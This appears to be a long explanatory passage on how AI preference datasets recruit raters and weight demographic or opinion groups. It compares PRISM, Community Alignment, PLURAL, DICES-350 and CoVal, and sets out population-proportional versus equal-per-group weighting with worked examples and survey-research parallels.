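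Prabhakaran and colleagues repeated the analysis on a larger dataset, in which 4,309 people from eight world regions judged whether social media comments were offensive. Region mattered more here. The index was 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe. The Sinosphere, the researchers' term for China and culturally related countries, scored 1.00 and seemed not to form a group. But its raters over 50 scored 2.23, and those between 30 and 50 scored 0.41. In the same dataset, men and women each scored close to 1, while the 41 people who chose neither label scored 2.17. That sample is small, but a gender question with only two options could not have recorded these people as a group.

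Which categories matter depends on the task. Age considerably affected judgments of offensiveness worldwide but not the American safety ratings. The researchers suggest starting with a broad pool in which many people rate the same items, testing which groupings show up in the ratings, and then recruiting people from those groups. This costs less than balancing the pool on every attribute from the start, though a pilot the size of their first study would be too small to detect the effects of most combinations of attributes.

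### How combinations multiply

Combining attributes can reveal what single attributes hide, but the number of groups grows quickly because it is the product of the number of options for each attribute. Two genders, four age bands and three levels of education make 24 groups, which leaves an average of about four people per group with the 100 people per country in PLURAL. Across five countries there are 120 groups, and adding six religious categories makes 720. A panel of 1,000 raters would then have an average of about 1.4 people per group.

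In the GRASP safety ratings, combining five racial categories with three age bands produced fifteen groups. Two of these groups, both Millennial, had only two raters each. The researchers did not test the combinations of race and age because some were too small.

Broader combinations can matter too, such as Brazilian women of any age, education or religion. Adding an "any" option to each attribute includes these and brings the count to 3 × 5 × 4 × 7 × 6, or 2,520 groups, including the whole population. These groups overlap, so they can't form a partition for weighting, but a developer may still want to check how well a model serves each of them.

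Many collectors avoid the multiplication by using marginal quotas, which set a target for each attribute separately. Suppose a collector wants a panel of 100 in which half are women and half belong to an ethnic minority. This panel meets both targets:

| | Majority | Minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Men | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The panel contains no minority women. If W is the number of women, M the number of minority members and N the size of the panel, the quotas guarantee at least W + M − N minority women, or none if that number is negative, and allow at most the smaller of W and M. Here, the panel could have anywhere from 0 to 50 minority women. Raising the quota for women to 60 would guarantee at least 10.

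A panel of 100 people can be half women and half ethnic minorities yet include no minority women. This would rarely happen by chance, since about 25 of the 100 would be minority women if gender and ethnicity were unrelated among the people who sign up. But recruitment isn't random, and a platform whose minority members are mostly men will supply fewer minority women. A report that lists only the totals for each attribute will still make the panel look balanced. Weighting can't correct the gap afterwards, because there are no responses from minority women to weight.

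### Fairness gerrymandering

Evaluation can have the same blind spot even when every combination is present. Suppose a developer tests a reward model on four groups of equal size and records how often it predicts their choices correctly.

| | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Men | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A model can look fair by gender and by ethnicity but do no better than a coin toss for women from the ethnic majority and men from the minority, who together make up half of the people. Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party. A training procedure that equalizes results for men and women and for each ethnicity can produce this pattern unintentionally because its objective doesn't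 rule it out.

To fix this, they require fairness for a very large family of subgroups, such as every combination of the recorded attributes. Because these subgroups can be too numerous to check one by one, they train two algorithms against each other. An auditor searches for the subgroup for which the current model is most unfair, and a learner adjusts the model to reduce that unfairness. Then the auditor searches again. They prove that the auditor's task can be computationally intractable in the worst case, but they found that standard machine learning methods handled it reasonably well in practice.

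In this remedy, Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's shortfall by its share of the population, so a gap of 40 percentage points for 1% of people counts the same as a gap of one point for 40% of people. This keeps the audit from flagging chance differences among a handful of people, but a small group can be served very badly before the audit flags it. The audit also covers only recorded attributes. If the form has no MENA box, combining the other answers may not identify that group.

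### Groups made from opinions

A developer can also group people by their opinions, regardless of country or demographics. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) did this in *Collective Constitutional AI*, when they asked the American public to help write a "constitution", a list of principles on which a language model is then trained. They recruited 1,002 adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, which the company that supplied the participants did not track.

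The participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. Most of the statements described how an AI should behave. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that they could not implement through training, which left 275 statements. The participants cast 38,252 votes.

Polis forms opinion groups from the votes alone. It starts with a table of votes, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Principal components analysis then finds the two directions in which the rows differ most and uses them to place each person on a flat map, so that people who voted alike lie close together. Next, k-means clustering divides the map into groups. It places a chosen number of centers, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each center to the average position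 of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. In this case it produced two groups.

Members of such a group vote similarly by construction, which is not guaranteed for any demographic category. The method can also pick up divisions that the collector did not ask about. For example, the researchers had no record of race, but a racial difference in opinion could still have influenced the clusters if it showed up in the votes.

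The groups then determined which statements entered the constitution. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by their group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated rates of agreement in all groups:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

The formula does not include group size, so it makes no distinction between a group of 900 members and a group of 100.

| Statement | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Agreement overall | GAC |
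|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.18 |
| Second | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

A simple vote ranks the first statement higher, while group-aware consensus ranks the second far higher. The group-aware scores would be the same if A had 100 members and B had 900. With the original sizes, a member of B who switches from disagreeing to agreeing with the second statement raises its score nine times as much as a member of A who does the same, because each member of B makes up nine times as large a share of their group.

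Group-aware consensus is therefore a strict form of equal-per-group weighting. Averaging the two rates would let strong support in A make up for weak support in B. Multiplying them allows much less of this, and the score is zero if nobody in one group agrees. The researchers chose multiplication to stop a large group from overriding a small one. A version weighted by group size could raise each rate to the power of the group's share, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The first statement would then score 0.77 and the second 0.70, so the majority's favorite would win again.

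The cutoff was 0.723. The score is the product of the two groups' estimated agreement rates, and neither rate can exceed 1, so every statement that passed had the estimated support of at least 72.3% of each group. The researchers arrived at this cutoff only by taking statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in the constitution Anthropic was already using, so that they could compare the two constitutions. The same cutoff would be stricter in a project with more groups, because the score falls as groups are added. Agreement of 85% in every group gives 0.72 with two groups but 0.52 with four.

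Opinion groups have drawbacks that demographic ones don't. The census doesn't count how many Americans belong to cluster B, so the only available figure is its share of the sample, which reflects any skew in recruitment. The clusters can also be artificial, since k-means divides people into as many groups as the researcher specifies, even when their opinions form a continuum. Zhang and colleagues found that scores in each country had a single peak in the middle. Splitting such a population in two would put the boundary where people are most concentrated and separate many who have nearly identical views.

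The formula protects only the clusters that the algorithm finds, so a small minority inside a large cluster can also go unprotected. If a cluster of 500 includes 30 people with a distinctive concern, their unanimous opposition lowers the cluster's rate of agreement by at most six percentage points.

Finally, clustering raters by their choices works only if they have judged the same comparisons. In PRISM, each prompt has a single rater, so two participants rarely share a comparison. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each, which makes it possible to look for opinion groups. Anyone collecting data who may want such groups later has to include from the start a set of comparisons that every rater sees.

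## Recruiting the sample: what existing datasets did

After choosing a population and a set of groups, a collector has to recruit people. Convenience sampling takes whoever is easiest to reach. Quota sampling sets a number of places for each category, such as 45 women and 45 men, and fills them as eligible people come along. Stratified sampling also sets a number for each group (or "stratum"), but selects people at random from a list of the group's members. These numbers can be proportional to each group's share of the population (proportionate allocation) or the same for every group (equal allocation).

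Quota sampling and random sampling can recruit the same number of people from a region but select different people. Recruiters could fill a quota of nine with students from one city, whereas a random draw from a list of residents gives everyone on the list the same chance of selection. Nearly all preference data come from convenience or quota samples because nobody has a list of the world's chatbot users to draw from.

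How to allocate raters depends on what the collector wants to estimate. Suppose the three regions from the earlier example have the same preferences as before and populations of 7 million, 2 million and 1 million, and the collector can afford 90 raters.

| Allocation | North | East | West | Typical error for the West | Typical error for everyone | Unweighted share preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
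| Proportionate | 63 | 18 | 9 | 15 points | 5 points | 51% |
| Equal | 30 | 30 | 30 | 8 points | 7 points, after reweighting | 40% |

The typical error for one region is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share preferring A and n is the number of raters. Equal allocation nearly halves the error for the West and makes the overall estimate somewhat worse. It also changes the winner to B, with 60%, if the collector averages all 90 answers without weights. Averaging an equal-allocation sample this way is equal-per-group weighting, even if the collector didn't intend it.

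### Whoever is at hand

Many preference judgments come from a very small pool of raters, sometimes from inside the organization that trains the model, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Others come from volunteers, as on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models. In one group of annotators the review describes, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. Even if all the others were women, each woman would need about eight times the weight of each man for the two sexes to count equally.

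Some projects don't recruit members of the group. For *CommunityBench* (2026), a test of how well models suit different online communities, three annotators proficient in English read a community's profile and chose which of two responses fitted it better. They were told to set aside their own bias. This method is cheap and covers many communities, but it records what outsiders infer from a profile, so it can't reveal preferences that the profile leaves out.

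### Quotas by country and region

PRISM is a quota sample with two parts. Kirk and colleagues recruited its 1,500 participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The British and American samples were matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and each needed at least 300 people. The match was imperfect, and the researchers later corrected part of the skew. Zhang and colleagues count 473 people across the two countries' balanced samples.

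For the rest of the world, Kirk and colleagues opened 33 country studies, one for each country where Prolific had more than one eligible worker. They set quotas to recruit a similar number of participants from each world region, and balanced each country by gender where they could. Without the quotas, Europeans would have dominated this part of the sample, because most of the remaining workers live in Europe. Equal numbers per region are still far from proportional to population, since Asia alone has more than half of the world's people.

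The finished dataset leans heavily towards the West. Agarwal and colleagues report that over 65% of participants are white, and that the United Kingdom and the United States, with about 5% of the world's population, supplied over 40% of them. Participants were born in 75 countries but live in only 38, so at least 37 of the birth countries are represented only by people who have left.

For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues instead wanted the raters in each of five countries to mirror that country's users of generative AI in age, gender, education and ethnicity. They had no figures on users' ethnicity, so they used national ones. A data-labeling company recruited the raters in spring 2025, but the sample missed the targets by a wide margin. A second round that autumn focused on the groups underrepresented in the first.

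The researchers then used an algorithm designed to choose members of citizens' assemblies to select a subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but gave up on balancing education.

| Country | All raters | Share | Estimated comparisons | Balanced subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,192 | 33% | 77,000 | 775 | 35% |
| Brazil | 703 | 20% | 46,000 | 575 | 26% |
| United States | 672 | 19% | 44,000 | 350 | 16% |
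| Italy | 531 | 15% | 34,000 | 290 | 13% |
| France | 505 | 14% | 33,000 | 225 | 10% |

The estimates are based on the assumption that raters in every country made an average of about 65 comparisons each, which is the total of 233,319 comparisons divided by the number of raters. This seems roughly true for India and Brazil. India has 1.70 times as many raters as Brazil, and Agarwal and colleagues got 1.65 times as many training pairs from the Indian data.

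Countries are weighted neither equally nor in proportion to their populations. India has about four times as many people as the United States but 1.8 times as many raters. Balancing within countries also changed the weights between them. Brazil and the United States started with almost the same number of raters, but Brazil has 64% more in the balanced subset because balancing removed a larger share of the American raters. Training on this subset to get a fairer mix of ages and genders therefore also gives Brazilians more influence relative to Americans.

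*Reflections* mistakenly identifies the annotators of Community Alignment as the 15,000 people in the survey on traditional and secular values described earlier. The polling company YouGov recruited those survey participants, 3,000 per country, and matched them on education and region as well.

### Equal numbers by design

The 104 Americans whose safety ratings showed such different patterns for White men and White women came from a dataset with equal allocation. For DICES-350, part of the dataset described in *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues planned to recruit 120 raters, ten for each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latino and White). They were studying how groups differ, and a sample in proportion to the population would have suited this poorly because it would have included very few Asian raters. Everyone rated the same conversations,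 so nobody gained extra weight by rating more of them.

The final pool had 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latino and 25 White raters, plus 13 multiracial raters who fitted none of the planned cells. The first four groups were nearly equal in size, but the age groups were uneven, with 49 raters from Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older raters. A plain average over this pool gives Asian Americans about 20% of the weight, roughly three times their share of the US population, and gives Generation Z almost half.

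PLURAL's sample is equal across countries and proportional within them. Agarwal and colleagues started from the Integrated Values Survey, which consists of face-to-face interviews with 156,658 people in 92 countries between 2017 and 2022. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. Within each country, they grouped people by sex, four age bands and three levels of education, and sampled each combination in proportion to its share of the population.

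They chose the number 100 by simulation. For each country and each candidate sample size, they drew 10,000 samples and measured how far each one was from the population with the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × Σ |share in the sample − share in the population|

The sum runs over all 24 combinations of sex, age and education. A distance of 0.05 means that 5% of the sample would have to switch to another combination for a perfect match. The researchers looked for the smallest sample size that kept the distance below 0.05 in 99% of draws, which was between 50 and 100 people for every country.

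This guarantees a good demographic match but not a precise estimate of opinion. If half of a country prefers A, the typical error with 100 people is still about five percentage points. When Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 models by the preferences of 100 randomly drawn participants at a time, the results were too noisy to separate the ten leading models clearly.

PLURAL has equal numbers of respondents from each country, so each Icelandic respondent stands for about 4,000 residents and each Indian respondent for nearly 15 million. Apart from the five countries used for testing, Agarwal and colleagues spread their selection evenly over eight cultural groups, three of which are European. As a result, eight of the 20 countries are in Europe, which has about 9% of the world's people, and Zimbabwe is the only one in sub-Saharan Africa. Pooling all 20 countries without weights preserves this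 distribution.

The respondents also never saw an AI's answer. A language model received each person's demographic profile and survey answers, invented a situation in which that person might ask for advice, and wrote one response the person should prefer and one the person should reject. A later step expanded both responses to read like a chatbot's. The roughly 500,000 resulting comparisons draw on a better sample of people than PRISM or Community Alignment, but a model inferred the preferences. Someone who told an interviewer that children should be obedient may still dislike a chatbot that recommends strictness.

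### A broad pool without a census

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank responses to sensitive prompts, then compared their rankings with its own rules for how its models should behave. About a third lived in the United States, leaving an average of 37 people in each of the other 18 countries. OpenAI describes the pool as varied in age, gender, race, education and AI use, but acknowledges that its entry criteria introduced selection bias.

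*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a further dataset from the same participants. They ranked responses, rated criteria for a good answer, such as whether it should take a side, and could add their own criteria. After cleaning, each prompt had contributions from about 17 people. If the prompts were assigned at random, about six of those 17 lived in the United States, and most of the other countries had no participants for a given prompt.

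The researchers also released a shorter version, CoVal-core, which keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, chosen for their high average ratings. They warn that it often reflects the dominant views in the pool. Because a third of the pool is in the United States, a view held by most Americans has a good chance of being kept, while a view held only in Kenya has almost none.

A follow-up study tested whether the criteria would predict new people's choices. It had 685 returning participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. Both groups preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, so the criteria seem to carry over to people who didn't write them. But the new participants averaged fewer than ten per country, too few to tell whether the criteria fail in any particular country.

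The table compares the designs. The last column assumes that every rater counts once and that nobody applies weights afterwards.

| Dataset | Groups and numbers | Matched on | Language | Who is missing | Weighting implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | UK and US, at least 300 places each; similar numbers per world region elsewhere | Age, ethnicity and gender in the UK and US; gender elsewhere where possible | English | Non-English speakers; people not on Prolific | UK and US over 40%; other regions roughly equal |
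| Community Alignment | 5 countries, 505 to 1,192 each | Age, gender and ethnicity, in the balanced subset | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | People without basic English | India a third; the rest 14% to 20% each |
| PLURAL | 20 countries, 100 each | Sex, age and education | Survey in local languages; comparisons in English | Everyone in other countries | Equal between countries, proportional within |
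| DICES-350 | 12 cells, about 10 each planned | Age and ethnicity | English | Everyone outside the US | Ethnic groups nearly equal; Generation Z almost half |
| OpenAI's study and CoVal | 19 countries; a third of about 1,000 people in the US | No quotas stated | English prompts; explanations in native languages | People who can't read English | US a third |

None of these datasets weights people in proportion to the world's population, and only PLURAL gives countries exactly equal weight. In the others, the balance between countries depended largely on where researchers could recruit.

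### Why quotas go unfilled

Prolific's workers are concentrated in a few rich countries, which limits even studies that need only a few dozen people. Agarwal and colleagues wanted residents to judge their country-specific models. They had survey data to train models for Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but they couldn't find enough participants in either country and dropped the test there.

The company that recruited for Community Alignment could usually invite people with the right characteristics, but many never completed the work. In India, 69% of the raters were men. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call, which led to incomplete or late ratings. They made up 4% of the raters in India and 12% in the United States.

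Quality checks then remove more people, and they remove a larger share of some groups than others. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters for DICES-350 and dropped 19, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Their published counts before and after show that they dropped 14 of the 61 men (23%) and 5 of the 62 women (8%). They dropped six of the 29 Black raters and none of the Latino raters. The checks may have been right in every case, but a collector who fills the quotas exactly and filters afterwards will end up with a different sample. Recruiting a reserve in each group or refilling the places can help correct this.

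### English as an entry requirement

Two thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English, but every rater had to know some English. The instructions were in English, and raters had to explain their choices in English so the vendor's staff could check them. The Hindi data therefore come from Hindi speakers who can also write English.

This requirement selects for educated people. In the balanced Indian subset, about 74% of raters had a degree or another post-secondary qualification, which most Indian adults don't have. Balancing on age, gender and ethnicity can't correct this, because each of those categories includes highly educated people. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues caution against treating the subset as fully representative.

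OpenAI removed part of the language barrier by letting participants justify their rankings in their native language, although they still had to read the prompts and responses in English. Removing the rest would take translated instructions and auditors for each language. Both are ordinary expenses in international polling, and the interviews behind PLURAL show that this work can be done on a large scale.

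### Ethnicity and religion

To fill a quota for an ethnic or religious group, a dataset's collectors must ask people which group they belong to, and the law may restrict that. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin or religious belief, with exceptions such as the person's explicit consent. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. Collectors can often ask with consent, but there may be no official counts to compare the answers with.

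Zhang and colleagues lacked these counts for three of their five countries and used substitutes. They divided people in France into immigrants and non-immigrants, in Italy into Italians and foreign nationals, and in India into Indo-Aryan, Dravidian (both originally names of language families) and other. A French citizen born in Paris to Algerian parents counts as a non-immigrant, so the French subset can be balanced on immigrant status and still include hardly anyone like her. The Indian categories leave out religion and caste.

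PRISM participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into broader categories by hand. Such answers are less useful for filling quotas, because a recruiter has to know someone's category before checking whether its quota is full.

### What raters can choose from

A perfectly recruited sample can still produce data in which the groups look alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one. If every response is secular, religious raters will pick the one with the best wording, and their choices won't show that they wanted a religious reply.

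This happens easily because collectors usually generate each response independently. If a model gives a religious reply with probability p, the chance that a set of four contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)⁴. With p = 4%, that is only 15%, which matches the earlier figure for sets with a traditional response. For survival values the share was 30%. Using many models doesn't help much either, since all 21 tested leaned the same way in English. Only 41% of the people surveyed had values within the range that the models' responses covered. Making the models' choice of words more random didn't reliably widen that range.

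To test whether this affects training, the researchers took the prompts from PRISM and replaced the human raters with a language model that always chose the response closer to a given value. They trained Llama models on these choices, then had the same language model compare each trained model's responses with the original model's. The table shows how often it preferred the larger trained model's responses after DPO, with 50% meaning no change.

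| Value the judge favored | Responses from one model | Responses from 21 models | Deliberately varied responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

In this experiment a single point of view made every choice, as if one group had all the weight, yet with ordinary responses the model barely moved towards traditional values. A developer who raises an underrepresented group's weight may therefore see little effect, and could wrongly conclude that the group's members want the same as everyone else.

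The researchers produced the varied responses in the last column by asking one model for four responses at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets containing a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival response from 30% to 53%. Community Alignment uses this method, with one ordinary response added to the first set in each conversation.

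The evidence that ordinary sampling fails is stronger than the evidence that this remedy is enough, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They measured success on two scales of values, but groups may differ in other ways, such as how blunt or formal they want an answer to be. The variety also depends on how a single Llama model represents diverse values, so views that it represents badly or not at all will still be missing.

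In PRISM, up to four models answered a participant's opening message, but from then on both responses came from the model the participant had liked best. These later responses were more alike, and their scores were closer together. For CoVal, OpenAI had a model write three responses to each prompt that covered different realistic opinions, and added one from GPT-4o. Participants could also express a preference for something none of the responses offered by writing a criterion for it, but nobody else rated those criteria. CoVal's scoring formula multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average rating that only its author rated.

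A pilot can show which responses are missing before the main collection starts. Before their large survey, Zhang and colleagues asked about 200 people in each of the five countries to judge sets of responses and to describe a better one if none was what they expected. Participants also wrote their ideal responses to four other prompts. The researchers sorted these texts by the values they expressed and used the results to decide which differences the survey should cover.

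## Choosing between population-proportional and equal-per-group weights

In the sample of 90 raters, with 30 from each region, response A received 40% of the choices in a plain average. Weighting the regions by their true sizes raised this to 51%. Collecting more ratings wouldn't settle which figure a developer should train on, because both come from the same answers and differ only in how much each region counts.

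One formula covers both rules and every compromise between them:

W_g = n_g^α / Σ_h n_h^α

Here n_g is the number of people in group g in the target population, and the sum runs over all groups, so the weights add up to 1. The developer chooses the exponent α, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement between raters. At α = 1, each group's weight is its share of the population. At α = 0, every n_g^α equals 1, so all groups have the same weight. At α = 0.5, the weights are proportional to the square roots of the groups' sizes. Each person in group g has a weight of W_g / n_g, which is proportional to n_g^(α − 1).

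| Rule | α | North | East | West | One person in the West counts as | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1 person in the North | 51% |
| Square root | 0.5 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 2.6 people in the North | 45.7% |
| Equal | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 7 people in the North | 40% |

Since 60% of people in the North prefer A and 30% do elsewhere, A's overall share is 0.3 + 0.3 × W_North. A wins only if the North has more than two thirds of the weight, which requires an α above about 0.9. Even a small step from proportional towards equal weighting therefore makes B win.

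The two rules don't always disagree. The gap between their results is

proportional result − equal result = Σ_g (s_g − 1/G) × (p_g − p̄)

where s_g is a group's share of the population, G is the number of groups, p_g is the share of the group preferring A, and p̄ is the plain average of the p_g. In the example, the three terms are 0.073, 0.013 and 0.023, which add up to the 11 points between 51% and 40%. The sum is zero when preferences have no linear relationship with group size. A developer can calculate it for every prompt that enough people have rated, and may find that the choice of rule matters for only some of them.

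Engineers who train speech recognition models use the same formula, with the amount of data in place of population, to decide how often to sample each language. In *Massively Multilingual ASR* (2020), which covered 50 languages, moving from α = 1 to α = 0 helped the languages with little data and hurt those with plenty. But α = 0.5 worked best even for the languages with little data. The researchers believe that equal sampling made the model overfit, learning the few recordings it had instead of the language. *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026), on Chinese dialects, gives the same reason for choosing a value between 0 and 1. Equal weighting poses the same risk in preference data when a group supplied only 100 comparisons. The parallel is limited because a model can learn to transcribe two languages correctly, but a single answer can't satisfy two groups if one prefers A and the other prefers B.

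### Correcting a sample and giving a group extra say

A weight can correct a skewed sample or deliberately give some people more influence than others. These uses are easy to confuse because both change the same number in the code. Suppose only 30 of a developer's 1,000 raters live in the West. Raising their weight could bring the West up to its share of the population, or it could give the West more influence than that share.

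| Region | Share of sample | Share of population | Correction per rater | Extra factor under equal weights | Final weight per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 85% | 70% | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| East | 12% | 20% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.78 |
| West | 3% | 10% | 3.33 | 3.33 | 11.1 |

Population-proportional weighting multiplies each rater's weight by their group's population share divided by its sample share. This moves A's result from 55.5% in the raw sample to 51%, the figure for the population. Equal weighting then applies a further factor, which lowers the result to 40%. With both factors, a rater in the West counts 28 times as much as one in the North. A factor of about 4 makes up for poor recruitment, and the remaining factor of 7 gives the West more influence relative to the North than their population shares would.

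Survey researchers routinely use weights to correct their samples. Kaminska (2020), in *Guide to Using Weights and Sample Design Indicators with ESS Data*, explains why the European Social Survey (ESS), a series of national polls, needs them. In most rounds, at least half of the countries draw a random sample of addresses and interview one person at each. Someone who lives alone is therefore twice as likely to be selected as someone who lives with one other adult. People also differ in how willing they are to take part. In one Austrian sample, weighting lowered the estimated share of people who never used the internet from 19.5% to 16.6% and raised the share who used it daily from 52.5% to 57.8%.

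Sana and colleagues apply the idea to training, using weights that represent demographic targets. They liken this to importance weighting, a standard adjustment for data drawn from a different distribution than the one of interest. Such weights correct only for differences that the chosen attributes can predict, so matching raters on age and gender wouldn't correct for Community Alignment's English requirement.

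Correcting a sample to match the population can also reduce a small group's weight. The ethnic groups in DICES-350 are nearly equal in size, so a correction would cut the weight of its Asian American raters by about two thirds. Whether a correction is right depends on facts about the population and the sample. Giving a group more weight than its population share needs a different justification, because there would be no reason to do it just to make the sample representative.

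### How surveys pool countries

Researchers who combine national surveys have faced this choice for decades. CESSDA's *Weights of survey data* points out that international projects often survey similar numbers of people in countries with very different populations, so anyone studying Europe as a whole has to adjust each country's share.

The European Social Survey provides an analysis weight that weights countries by population. It multiplies the post-stratification weight, which corrects the sample within a country, by a population weight, which reflects the country's size. If Germany and Austria each supplied 2,000 interviews, a German interview would count about nine times as much as an Austrian one in the pooled result. Kaminska recommends the analysis weight as the default for every analysis. It also works for a single country, where the population weight is the same for everyone and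 so makes no difference.

The World Values Survey supplies a weight with the opposite effect. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), a catalog entry for the Philippine data, lists an "equilibration weight" of 0.833 for each of the 1,200 respondents, so together they count as 1,000 people. When every country has the same total, a pooled average gives the Philippines, with well over 100 million people, the same weight as a country of one million.

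The ESS analysis weight corresponds to α = 1 between countries and the equilibration weight to α = 0. The analysis weight gives an estimate of the average opinion across all people, while the equilibration weight gives the average of the country means, with each country counted equally. A developer training one model for people in many countries usually needs the average across people. The average across countries is more useful for studying how national cultures differ, which is also why PLURAL's 100 respondents per country suit comparisons better than pooling.

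### What prediction error can settle

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared proportional, equal and "inverse" weights for predicting how a country's people would answer a survey question without asking any of them. Equal weights performed best on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,088 survey questions with real answers from 131 countries.

In their method, a language model first selects attributes relevant to the question. The method always includes age and gender, while education, religion and ethnicity are optional. It crosses the attributes and estimates each group's size by multiplying the attributes' separate shares. A model then removes groups it rates as implausible, which leaves about 32 per question and country. For each remaining group, a model generates a typical member and several opinions such people might hold. The method converts each opinion into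 probabilities for the possible answers, averages these within each group, and then combines the groups.

The researchers measured error by the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predicted answers P and the real ones Q:

distance = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

M is the average of P and Q, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The distance is 0 for a perfect prediction and about 0.83 when P and Q have no answers in common.

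| Model predicting the answers | Proportional | Equal | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 |

Equal weights reduced the error by 0.5% to 2.9%. These differences are larger than the variation between repeated runs, but small compared with the method's advantage over its main alternative, Modular Pluralism, which had errors of 0.33 to 0.36. The effect of equal weights also depends on the test. On a subset of questions about health and the environment, equal and proportional weights were practically tied for Mistral-7B. On the same subset, proportional weights did better than equal ones for Phi-3.5 under a measure that accounts for the order of the answer options.

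The inverse rule is a weak test of favoring small groups. It makes a group's weight proportional to 1 − w, where w is the group's share of the population, so a group half the size of another doesn't get twice the weight. A Belgian example in the paper has 29 groups, with shares from 0.016% to 11.7%. The inverse rule gives each group between 3.2% and 3.6% of the weight, and equal weighting gives each 3.4%. The two rules are nearly the same with that many groups, which explains their nearly identical errors.

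None of this shows that equal weighting is fairer. The prediction target was the whole country's answer, in which large groups count for more than small ones. If every group's predicted answer and estimated size had been correct, proportional weighting would have reproduced the national answer exactly. Equal weighting can beat it only when some of those predictions or size estimates are wrong.

Suppose a model predicts that 80% of people in the North prefer A, when the true figure is 60%, but correctly predicts 30% for the East and West. Proportional weights give an overall prediction of 65%, and equal weights give 47%. The true figure is 51%, so equal weights come closer, because they give the inaccurate estimate for the North less influence. This error calls for a better estimate for the North and does not justify giving a person in the West seven times the say of one in the North.

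Wu and colleagues looked for such a pattern in their own data. In poorer countries, the third of groups with the largest weights had 13.8% more error than the third with the smallest, but in rich countries the gap was 1.8%. They measured each group's predicted answers against the country's answers instead of the group's own, so any real difference between a group and its country also counts as error. They made a separate comparison with the real answers of matching respondents, but it tested the value of generating several opinions per group and didn't compare weighting rules.

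The group sizes are uncertain too. Multiplying separate shares assumes that the attributes are independent, for example that Muslims in Belgium have the same ages and education as everyone else. The plausibility filter then removed combinations that describe real people. In the Belgian example, it kept no Muslims over 65 or with tertiary education. The four remaining Muslim groups have 2.5% of the weight under the proportional rule and 14% under the equal one, while people over 65 go from 24% to 45%. Older Belgians get almost half of the weight because of how many combinations survived the filter, not because anyone decided they should. Wu and colleagues caution that equal weighting is "not a universal fairness rule".

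### The case for counting persons equally

If raters are only evidence of what a population thinks, in Coyne's sense, then choosing the population also determines the weights. For example, an estimate of what Brazilians find offensive should weight each group by its share of Brazil's population. Weighting becomes a moral question when preferences are used to decide how a model will behave for people who disagree about how it should behave.

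The simplest defense of proportional weights is that people have equal standing. Two women who use the same chatbot, one in the North and one in the West, have the same claim on how it answers. Equal weights give the woman in the West seven times the influence because her region has fewer people. Anyone proposing equal weights owes the woman in the North a reason she could accept, and the size of her region is a weak one. Proportional weighting, unlike equal weighting, also gives the same result when someone splits or merges groups.

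A utilitarian gets to the same rule by adding up welfare. If everyone gains one unit from getting the response they prefer, A produces 510 units among the 1,000 people and B produces 490. Total welfare is the sum over groups of the number of members times their average gain, so each group's weight is proportional to its size (α = 1).

This argument assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. If B's supporters gain 5% more than A's, B produces 514.5 units and wins. Ordinary comparisons can't reveal this, because a click records which response a person preferred but not by how much. Weighting groups equally wouldn't reliably fix the problem, because small groups don't always care more. The remedy would be to find out how much people have at stake and weight them by that.

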